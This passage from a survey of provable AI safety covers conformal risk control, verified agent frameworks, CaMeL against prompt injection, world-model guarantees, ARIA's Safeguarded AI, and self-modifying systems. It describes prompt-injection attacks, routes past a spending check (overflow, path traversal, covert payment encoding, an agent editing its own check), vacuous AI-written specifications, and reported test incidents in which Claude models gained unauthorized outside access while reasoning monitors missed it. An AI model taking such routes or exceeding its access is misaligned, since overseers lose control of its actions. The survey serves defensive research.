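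The result depends heavily on the user's estimate of the share of candidates that are harmful. Suppose the classifier passes 1% of harmful candidates and 90% of harmless ones. If 10% of candidates are harmful, about 0.12% of those that pass are harmful. If an attacker's prompt makes 90% of candidates harmful, about 9% of those that pass the same classifier are harmful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attacks unlike the test data may undermine the guarantee, and suggest updating the data and the estimate continuously.

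The guarantee also assumes that similar inputs get similar scores from the classifier and that the labelled examples cover the possible inputs well. Kim and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of examples needed to keep both kinds of classifier error below α. This limit grows as α^(−2m), where m is the number of input dimensions, so with only ten dimensions, halving α multiplies it by about a million. Text has far more than ten dimensions, though fewer examples than the limit may be enough in practice. In this experiment the labels came from another model's safety scores, so the guaranteed rate is for harm as judged by that model.

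*Conformal risk control* doesn't need an estimate of how common harm is. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) describes the set-up: a loss between 0 and B measures how bad each result is, and the loss never rises as a threshold becomes stricter. The method tries thresholds on n labelled examples and picks the least strict one that satisfies

(total loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

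For example, a filter could delete doubtful claims from a model's answers, with a loss of 1 for any answer that still contains a false claim. With 999 examples and α at 5%, the developer must choose a threshold that leaves false claims in at most 49 answers. To guarantee an error rate of at most one in a million, the developer would need at least 999,999 examples, even if none of them contained a false claim after filtering.

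*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that deleting claims often leaves answers incomplete or unhelpful. Some systems use a language model to repair the filtered text, but the repair can introduce new false claims that the threshold does not cover.

The guarantee requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the new case could equally well have appeared anywhere among the examples. An attacker can break this assumption, as with the filter thresholds described earlier. The promised rate is also an average, so the rate on one subject can be much higher. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an exact guarantee for each individual input is generally impossible with finite data, so researchers aim for intermediate guarantees, such as one for each topic.

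A guarantee for a whole system also may not show where its errors arise. Some companies send each question to a cheap model first and pass it to a larger one if the first has low confidence in its answer. According to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), existing guarantees for such systems don't by themselves show how much each stage adds to the risk.

The table compares the methods.

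| Method | Inputs covered | What it guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar mask | Every prompt | No finished text breaks the grammar | The grammar captures the safety requirement |
| VALID | Every prompt | A limit on the probability of each off-topic text | The guide gives such texts very low probability |
| BEAVER | One prompt at a time | Lower and upper bounds on the probability of passing a checker | The checker is right, and the model runs with the same settings |
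| Search for harmful responses | One prompt at a time | A lower bound on the probability of harm | The classifier of harm is right |
| Consensus sampling | Every prompt, but useful only where s models are safe | At most R times the average risk of the s safest models | At least s models are safe; they must overlap to give answers |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | As above | The same bound plus (1 − Z)^R · ρ | As above, but safety also depends on overlap |
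| Almost-sure alignment | Every prompt for which some policy stays within the budget | Total cost stays within the budget with probability one | The cost model captures harm, and the system finds a suitable policy |
| Chance-constrained selection | Prompts like those in the test data | A chosen limit on the probability of harm | Correct labels, good coverage, a correct estimate of how common harm is, and a safe default |
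| Conformal risk control | A random prompt from the same source as the examples | A chosen limit on the expected loss | Exchangeable data, and a bounded loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter |

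## Can unsafe effects be made impossible at the boundary between an agent and its tools?

A token mask's guarantee holds for every prompt because its proof assumes nothing about how the model scores the tokens. The same approach can work for an AI agent's tools. A language model only produces text, and a separate program, the agent framework, reads that text and opens the file, sends the email or makes the payment. If a proof shows that the framework never carries out a forbidden request, no text the model produces can cause a forbidden effect.

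*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) turns this idea into a method and applies it to PocketFlow, a small framework. As with a shield, the proof covers only this program, not the neural network.

### A proof that assumes nothing about the model

The method starts with a *typed action interface*, a fixed list of the kinds of action the framework accepts and the details each must contain. For example, an interface might offer only Read(path) and Pay(recipient, amount). A parser turns the model's text into one of these actions, which the framework then either carries out or rejects.

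Moon and Varshney write the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They declare the model as a procedure that returns an action but contains no code, so the verifier must allow for any action of the right type at every step (*havoc* semantics). The same proof therefore covers a confused model, a model that follows a hacker's instructions and a model that is trying to break the rules. In control theory terms, the model's requests are the disturbance, and the framework's response is the output that must be safe for every request.

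### A spending limit

Suppose an agent may pay out at most $1,000 in total. The framework stores a running total s, which starts at 0. When the model requests a payment of a dollars, the framework does one of two things:

- If a ≥ 0 and s + a ≤ 1,000, it adds a to s and then sends the payment.
- Otherwise, it refuses and changes nothing.

Let P be the amount that has actually left the account. The invariant that proves the limit is

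P ≤ s ≤ 1,000

The invariant holds at the start, when P and s are both 0. If the framework accepts a request, s rises by a, and the check keeps it within 1,000. P also rises by a, or stays the same if the payment fails. If the framework refuses the request, neither changes. The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests in any order.

The requirement is only P ≤ 1,000, but the framework checks s, not P, so the proof must also show that P never exceeds s. This is why the framework updates s before it sends the money. If it sent the money first and crashed before the update, P could exceed s.

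Attempting the proof can also reveal mistakes in the code. Without the condition a ≥ 0, the model could request a payment of −$5,000. The bank would presumably ignore it, but s would fall to −5,000 and the model could then spend $6,000. The verifier would reject the code without this condition because a negative payment could break P ≤ s.

A less obvious mistake is letting the sum overflow. If the program stores cents as 32-bit integers, the largest possible value is 2,147,483,647, and adding 1 to it gives a large negative number. After a payment of one cent, a request for about $21 million would make s + a negative and pass the check. Writing the check as a ≤ 1,000 − s avoids the overflow.

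Refusing a payment always preserves the invariant, so this rule never needs a backup action like the car's brakes.

### From the rule to the program

A real framework is more complicated than the rule it enforces. It might store a list of payments instead of a total, for example. Moon and Varshney therefore use two models, an abstract one that expresses the policy and a detailed one of how the framework operates. They prove that the detailed model *refines* the abstract one. A function translates each detailed state into an abstract state, which in this example means adding up the list. The proof then has three parts:

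- The starting states match. An empty list adds up to 0.
- Every detailed step matches an abstract step with the same action. Adding a $300 payment to the list matches adding 300 to s, and a refusal matches no change.
- If the abstract step obeys the policy, so does the detailed step.

If the abstract model obeys the policy for every possible sequence of actions, and the detailed model refines the abstract model, then by the soundness theorem every step of the detailed model obeys the policy, whatever chooses the actions. The proof takes any run of the detailed model and replaces each step with its matching abstract step, which gives a run of the abstract model with the same actions. This abstract run obeys the policy by assumption, and the third part of the refinement proof shows that the detailed run therefore obeys it too.

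Dafny checks both assumptions, but applying the theorem to a real agent requires a third, which Dafny can't check. Moon and Varshney call this assumption *effect exclusivity*, meaning that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the interface.

### What the PocketFlow proof says

The PocketFlow interface has four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in a workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take up to a set number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify each path through the agent's workflow, and its compiler then translated the program into Python. When Moon and Varshney sent the Python program both permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

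A reader still has to check that the proved statement matches the intended policy. The PocketFlow theorem guarantees that every recorded file path starts with the workspace folder. The path "/workspace/../secrets" starts with "/workspace", but ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to "/secrets", outside the workspace. The theorem protects other folders only if the program resolves such paths before it checks them.

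This risk grows when AI writes the specification. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write the specifications and proofs, using between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens per run. A model under pressure to produce a proof might write a specification that merely describes what the code already does, or one that demands nothing. To prevent the first, the model writes the safety property without access to the code. To catch the second, the specification has to pass three tests:

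- Dafny must be able to read it and check its types within 30 seconds.
- Verification must fail when the invariant is reduced to almost nothing and the proofs are left blank.
- Verification must fail when a language model inserts a plausible mistake.

All four runs passed these tests, but one of the proofs had a serious gap. The agent could read only documents on an approved list, and the template for the safety property had no field for documents. When the model was given access to the code as an experiment, it left the template's field for tool calls empty. The theorem that every recorded tool call was on the approved list was then true only because the record was always empty. Without access to the code, the model used the same field to represent documents, so the theorem was not trivially true. Moon and Varshney propose another test to check that each part of the safety property applies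 to something that can happen.

A theorem can also be weaker than its description. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, proves that a commercial agent system performs input and output only after a governance check. But the formal safety property requires only that one check come before all input and output, even if that check fails. A system could satisfy it by running one check, ignoring a refusal and then carrying out all of the model's requests. McCann's system is written to stop after a failed check, but the safety property doesn't require this.

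### Enforcing rules without proving the whole layer

Other designs also put the rules outside the model, but less of the software that enforces them has been proved correct. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects against *prompt injection*, in which an instruction planted in an email or web page takes control of an agent. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL uses two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python, while the other extracts information from untrusted documents and cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

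Suppose a user asks the agent to send a confidential report to a client whose address is in a file. An instruction hidden in the file can't add a step to the plan, because the planning model never reads the file. It might still cause the model that does read it to return an attacker's address. The interpreter can then block the email, because the attacker isn't among the report's permitted readers.

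*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of prompt injection tests, with comparable task performance. But *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that CaMeL's use of Python prevents strong guarantees about where information flows, partly because errors can change which steps run. For example, a plan might stop with an error if a secret file contains the word "merger" and otherwise send a harmless email. The email's arrival reveals that the word is absent, and labels on the email's contents don't catch this. The paper recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security.

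*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, when the agent starts a bank transfer and the recipient is not a family member, the rule asks the user for confirmation. This rule keeps no running total, so it can't enforce a spending limit.

In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous robot actions, and all traffic violations by self-driving cars, while adding only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 were less effective, identifying 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot hazards, and preventing law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios.

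These are measured rates, not guarantees. Code is difficult because a program can delete a file in many ways, and a condition such as "the command is destructive" has to recognize them all. AgentSpec also allows a rule to respond by having a language model examine the proposed action, and such a rule again depends on the model's judgement.

According to Moon and Varshney, VeriGuard, another 2025 system, verifies policy code generated by a language model. A proof about such code may show that a function rejects every forbidden payment, but it doesn't by itself show that the framework calls the function before every payment or follows its result. Containment verification includes those steps in the proof.

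### The falling cost of proofs

The main objection to verifying software has long been the amount of work it takes. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Its developers proved that its code follows a formal specification of what the kernel should do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives 20 person-years for the verification.

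Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code to help verify xv6, a kernel of similar size (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove that programs built from 123 open-source libraries don't crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what those proofs cover, and OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives their size.

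| | seL4 | xv6 | 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | 7,500 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 239 test programs |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines | about 180 million lines |
| Time | about 20 person-years | 102 days | a few weeks |
| What the proof shows | The code follows its specification | The kernel maintains its invariants, and several programs print the right output | No crash, memory error or failed assertion for inputs under 64 megabytes |

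The three projects prove different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. The seL4 team also had to invent many of its tools. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still had to plan the xv6 proof in detail, and their instructions to Claude were about three times as long as their paper. But the 102 days include building the framework for the proof, and xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

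The xv6 proof is about nine times as long per line of code as seL4's, but people have to read only the theorem, not the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a small program called a proof checker rejects every invalid step.

The library proofs began as *fuzz tests*, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that no input under the size limit makes the program crash, run into a memory error or fail one of its own checks. Some libraries needed repairs first. The proofs assume a simplified Linux system, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a program that does one thing at a time. They don't cover faulty hardware or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared code when it starts.

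They also don't show that a library gives the right answer. A payment library that always paid the wrong person without crashing would meet the requirement. Ruling out memory errors still matters at an agent's boundary, because attackers often use them to take control of a program through its input. If the parser that reads the model's text had a memory error, a carefully chosen text might bypass the spending check.

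According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard, and wrote an interpreter for part of Python with a proof that it follows the language's rules. CaMeL depends on this kind of interpreter, but a guarantee against leaks would need a different theorem. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof about everything a Linux process does while it runs one program on an x86 processor, a type far more widely used than RISC-V.

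As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. A test described in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) supports them. In 105 million runs, it found no memory errors in the verified program's own code, but it did find two bugs, both in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

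### What can still go wrong

The spending limit doesn't stop an agent from paying a swindler $900, and a rule about who may receive email doesn't stop it from sending a permitted recipient false figures or a threat. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the method's scope, because the policy can refer only to actions, their details and the state of the system.

They include leaks of secrets to unapproved destinations among the harms the method can prevent, but an approved action can also carry a secret. A payment between one cent and ten dollars has 1,000 possible amounts, so it can encode almost 10 bits. Twenty-six such payments, totaling at most $260, could pass a 256-bit encryption key to anyone who can see the amounts.

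The guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the actions is "run this command", the framework can approve the action without knowing what the command will do, and by Rice's theorem no general algorithm can predict that. Programming agents often need such an action, so their boundary has to be lower down, in the operating system. The xv6 theorem includes such a boundary. A user can run any unverified program in a restricted mode, where it can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those it was given already open. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not proved that one program can't learn another's secrets.

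Most agents run on systems without such proofs. In April 2026, security researchers disclosed Copy Fail, a flaw that for nearly a decade had let ordinary programs gain full control of Linux machines. An agent that could exploit such a flaw wouldn't need the framework's permission to read a file. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the verified framework inside a sandbox, which limits what the whole process can do but usually has no proof of its own.

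Timing can break the guarantee even without an attack. The PocketFlow model handles one action at a time, so the proof holds for a single copy of the spending check. If a company ran two copies at once, both might read a total of $600, each approve a $400 payment, and together bring the total to $1,400.

Effect exclusivity is also easy to break by accident. A password that someone forgot to remove or an open network connection gives the agent a route that the proof doesn't cover. In several security tests in 2026, environments that were supposed to be simulations were connected to the internet.

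## Does a proof about a model of the world hold in the world?

The containment proof for an agent framework assumes that all of the agent's effects pass through one interface. No proof about the program can show that this is true of the physical computer running it. All guarantees about physical or social outcomes rest on such assumptions, because a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the world.

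### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to make those assumptions explicit. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
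- A *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, with a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and over-approximate those effects where feasible. A token mask needs no world model because its guarantee covers only the text, but a guarantee that the text never leads to an injury would need one.

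Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
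| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a verifier strong from level 8, where it can calculate how much of the space of possible states it has yet to check. In an earlier, bolder proposal, *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only path that guarantees control of artificial general intelligence.

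The world model may be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for that. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a controller adjusts a power grid once a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed probability of safety is 87% for a day and practically zero for a year. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about 2·10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, showing that ε is this small would take about 300 years of records with no errors in the model.

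### Can anyone model what a DNA sequence will do?

One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is a screen for machines that make DNA to order. The screen should reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxic substances, and accept useful ones. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease.

Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, credits Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds with the most substantial critiques. The DNA screen illustrates the main objections, the first being that we lack an accurate model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likens what the screen would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

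Even a perfect model would need the starting conditions as input. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on the cells it reaches, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody can measure every cell in a body. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, takes up 1.4 million gigabytes.

Harm is also hard to define. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Hatfield-Dodds challenges readers to write a world model and a specification that would block unsafe outcomes in a biology lab without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for work on engineered genes that spread through wild populations. Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, adds that after decades of refinement, the field's security proofs still turn out to contain mistakes or use the wrong definition of security.

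Ammann replies that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can support a proof if the temperature does stay below 50.

For DNA, the simplest sound model treats every sequence as harmful until someone has approved it. In a comment on Ammann's article, Omohundro suggests such a screen, in which a biosafety board would list the safe sequences and the machine would make nothing else. The proof then involves no biology, because it has to show only that the machine checks each order against the list and can't work without the check.

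This answers the objection about modelling, but the resulting guarantee is much narrower. There are about 10¹²⁰ possible sequences of 200 letters, so the list will omit almost all of them, including any that researchers have newly designed. The board must still judge which new sequences are safe and what the approved ones could do in combination, and no proof covers those judgements. A list could work well for a laboratory that makes the same few hundred sequences every year, but it would suit Esvelt's poorly.

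Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that if AI systems can become powerful enough to carry out complicated plans that endanger humanity, it must be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. The DNA screen suggests otherwise, because an attacker needs only one harmful sequence that works, while the screen has to be right about every sequence it accepts. They argue more convincingly that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least lets others examine those beliefs.

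The machine must also match the one in the proof. A customer can't easily tell whether someone has changed its circuits since the proof was written. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, but this kind of physical guarantee is untested. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that nobody would make a provably unpickable lock by the end of 2026. One of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, but later put the chance of such a lock being made by then below 10% because no relevant project had started.

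### A model that allows for surprises

A power grid suits the approach better. Engineers understand the physics, measure the grid constantly, and can define a power shortage precisely.

A hypothetical controller plans the electricity supply for the next five minutes. In its world model, demand stays between 28 and 32 gigawatts, and at most one power station fails, with a loss of at most 1.5 gigawatts. If the controller keeps 33.5 gigawatts available, a shortage is impossible under these assumptions.

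The model specifies a set of things people might do instead of predicting what they will do, and the proof must hold for everything in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this technique, known as *nondeterminism*. It works here because the grid can handle any demand in the range. It would not work for a proof that a chatbot never manipulates its users. A model in which users may react in any way includes users who believe everything they read, and narrowing the range of reactions would require a theory of psychology that nobody has. One commenter on Ammann's article asked how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or even specify that an AI must not exploit it.

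If two stations fail at once, the grid's guarantee no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor that compares observations with the world model, and a backup system that takes over when the two don't match. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's article, calls monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

That objection goes too far, because the proof shows that the grid is safe if the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it is. But a monitor can't restore the guarantee if it detects the problem too late. If two 1.5-gigawatt stations fail in the same second while demand is at 32 gigawatts, the grid is already 1.5 gigawatts short when the alarm sounds, and the backup can only cut off some customers. Like a Simplex backup, it has to take over before failure becomes unavoidable. A monitor would be more useful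 if demand crept above the forecast over several weeks.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. Shorter periods make each proof easier, but they reduce the long-run risk only if someone improves the model between approvals.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 with Dalrymple as director and runs until the end of 2027. One of its aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's outputs. Nine teams received funding in 2025 to work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded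 ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025, the programme cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the nine teams' projects will run to completion, but a planned second phase of applications to physical systems will not go ahead. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser.

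In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann sets out the revised plan, which moves £18 million into tools that let AI agents produce formal models and proofs. Ammann also concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects.

The programme has moved to an area where the critics' objections to world models have less force. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it doesn't show that the critics were right. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A proof about a firewall needs a model of software and of what attackers can send, while a proof that the grid stays stable also needs a model of the grid. Ammann still plans to extend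 the work to physical systems as the tools improve. He observes that as proofs get larger, trusting them depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described each test as a simulation without internet access, but the test environments were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration.

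One could argue that such a test is safe for outside systems because nothing inside the environment can affect anything outside it. Like a containment proof, this argument holds however badly the model behaves. The logic is valid, but the assumption about the world was false, because a state that the testers assumed to be unreachable was reachable. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

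The (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation doesn't help much with errors like this one. A small ε can describe a power station that fails occasionally, but a misconfigured environment is wrong on every run until someone fixes it. Anthropic initially searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access.

A run-time check might have caught the mistake if it had tested the connection directly. Anthropic later tried several new monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied most closely. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning missed the most worrying incident because they relied on the model's statement that its surroundings were simulated. An automatic test of whether the environment can contact an outside computer doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

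Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given a Claude model internet access. A guarantee for that test would have had to rely on limits on what the model could do online, not on isolation.

### Which proofs survive a change to the system?

Developers often retrain their models, so an AI system can change while the world stays the same. Whether a guarantee still holds after retraining depends on whether its proof refers to the part that changed.

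| Guarantee | After the main model is retrained |
|---|---|
| Bounds on a neural network's outputs | Verify again, because the proof refers to the old weights |
| BEAVER's bounds on a language model | Compute again for every prompt |
| Barriers on hidden states | Train and check again, because the same vector may now lead to different text |
| Filter thresholds set from examples | Collect new examples if the outputs have changed |
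| VALID's limit on off-topic texts | Still holds if the guide model and settings are the same |
| Token masks, shields and verified agent frameworks | Still hold if the vocabulary, dynamics and tools are the same |

The guarantees in the last two rows still hold because their proofs allow the main model to produce any output. They would also hold if the model retrained itself, as long as it couldn't alter the component that enforces the rule. An agent with permission to edit its own framework could delete the spending check, and the proof would then no longer apply to the running program.

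Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether an algorithm could predict the effect of such changes in general. Let Φ be a procedure that turns any program x into a modified program Φ(x). The theorem is that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x. One condition is that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Another is that a program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe and stays unsafe under Φ. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

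Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even if we know the current program is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ produces a program that answers at most one input. The next program is therefore never safe, and anyone who knows the current one is safe can predict this. No algorithm can decide whether the current program is safe, but that already follows from Rice's theorem.

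The conclusion does hold for some other procedures. Suppose a harmless program stores the code of another program, M, and will be replaced by a successor that runs M and takes a forbidden action if M ever finishes. As in the earlier argument about filters for programs, no algorithm can decide for every M whether the successor is safe, even though we know the current program is safe.

The paper also claims that lasting certification is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. But a system could rewrite itself every day, installing each new version only if it comes with a safety proof that passes a fixed checker. If the checker is sound and the system can't alter or bypass it, every installed version is safe, and the behaviour can keep changing indefinitely. The checker will reject some safe versions, as any sound checker for programs will. Gumbau Mezquita discusses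 such designs and treats them as giving up some of the generality that the paper uses to define AGI, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

Gumbau Mezquita states that the result does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that exhaustive search can in principle check any fixed, finite system. The paper also warns that if the check comes after a modification, the new version acts before anyone has certified it. The design with a fixed checker avoids this by requiring the proof before installation.
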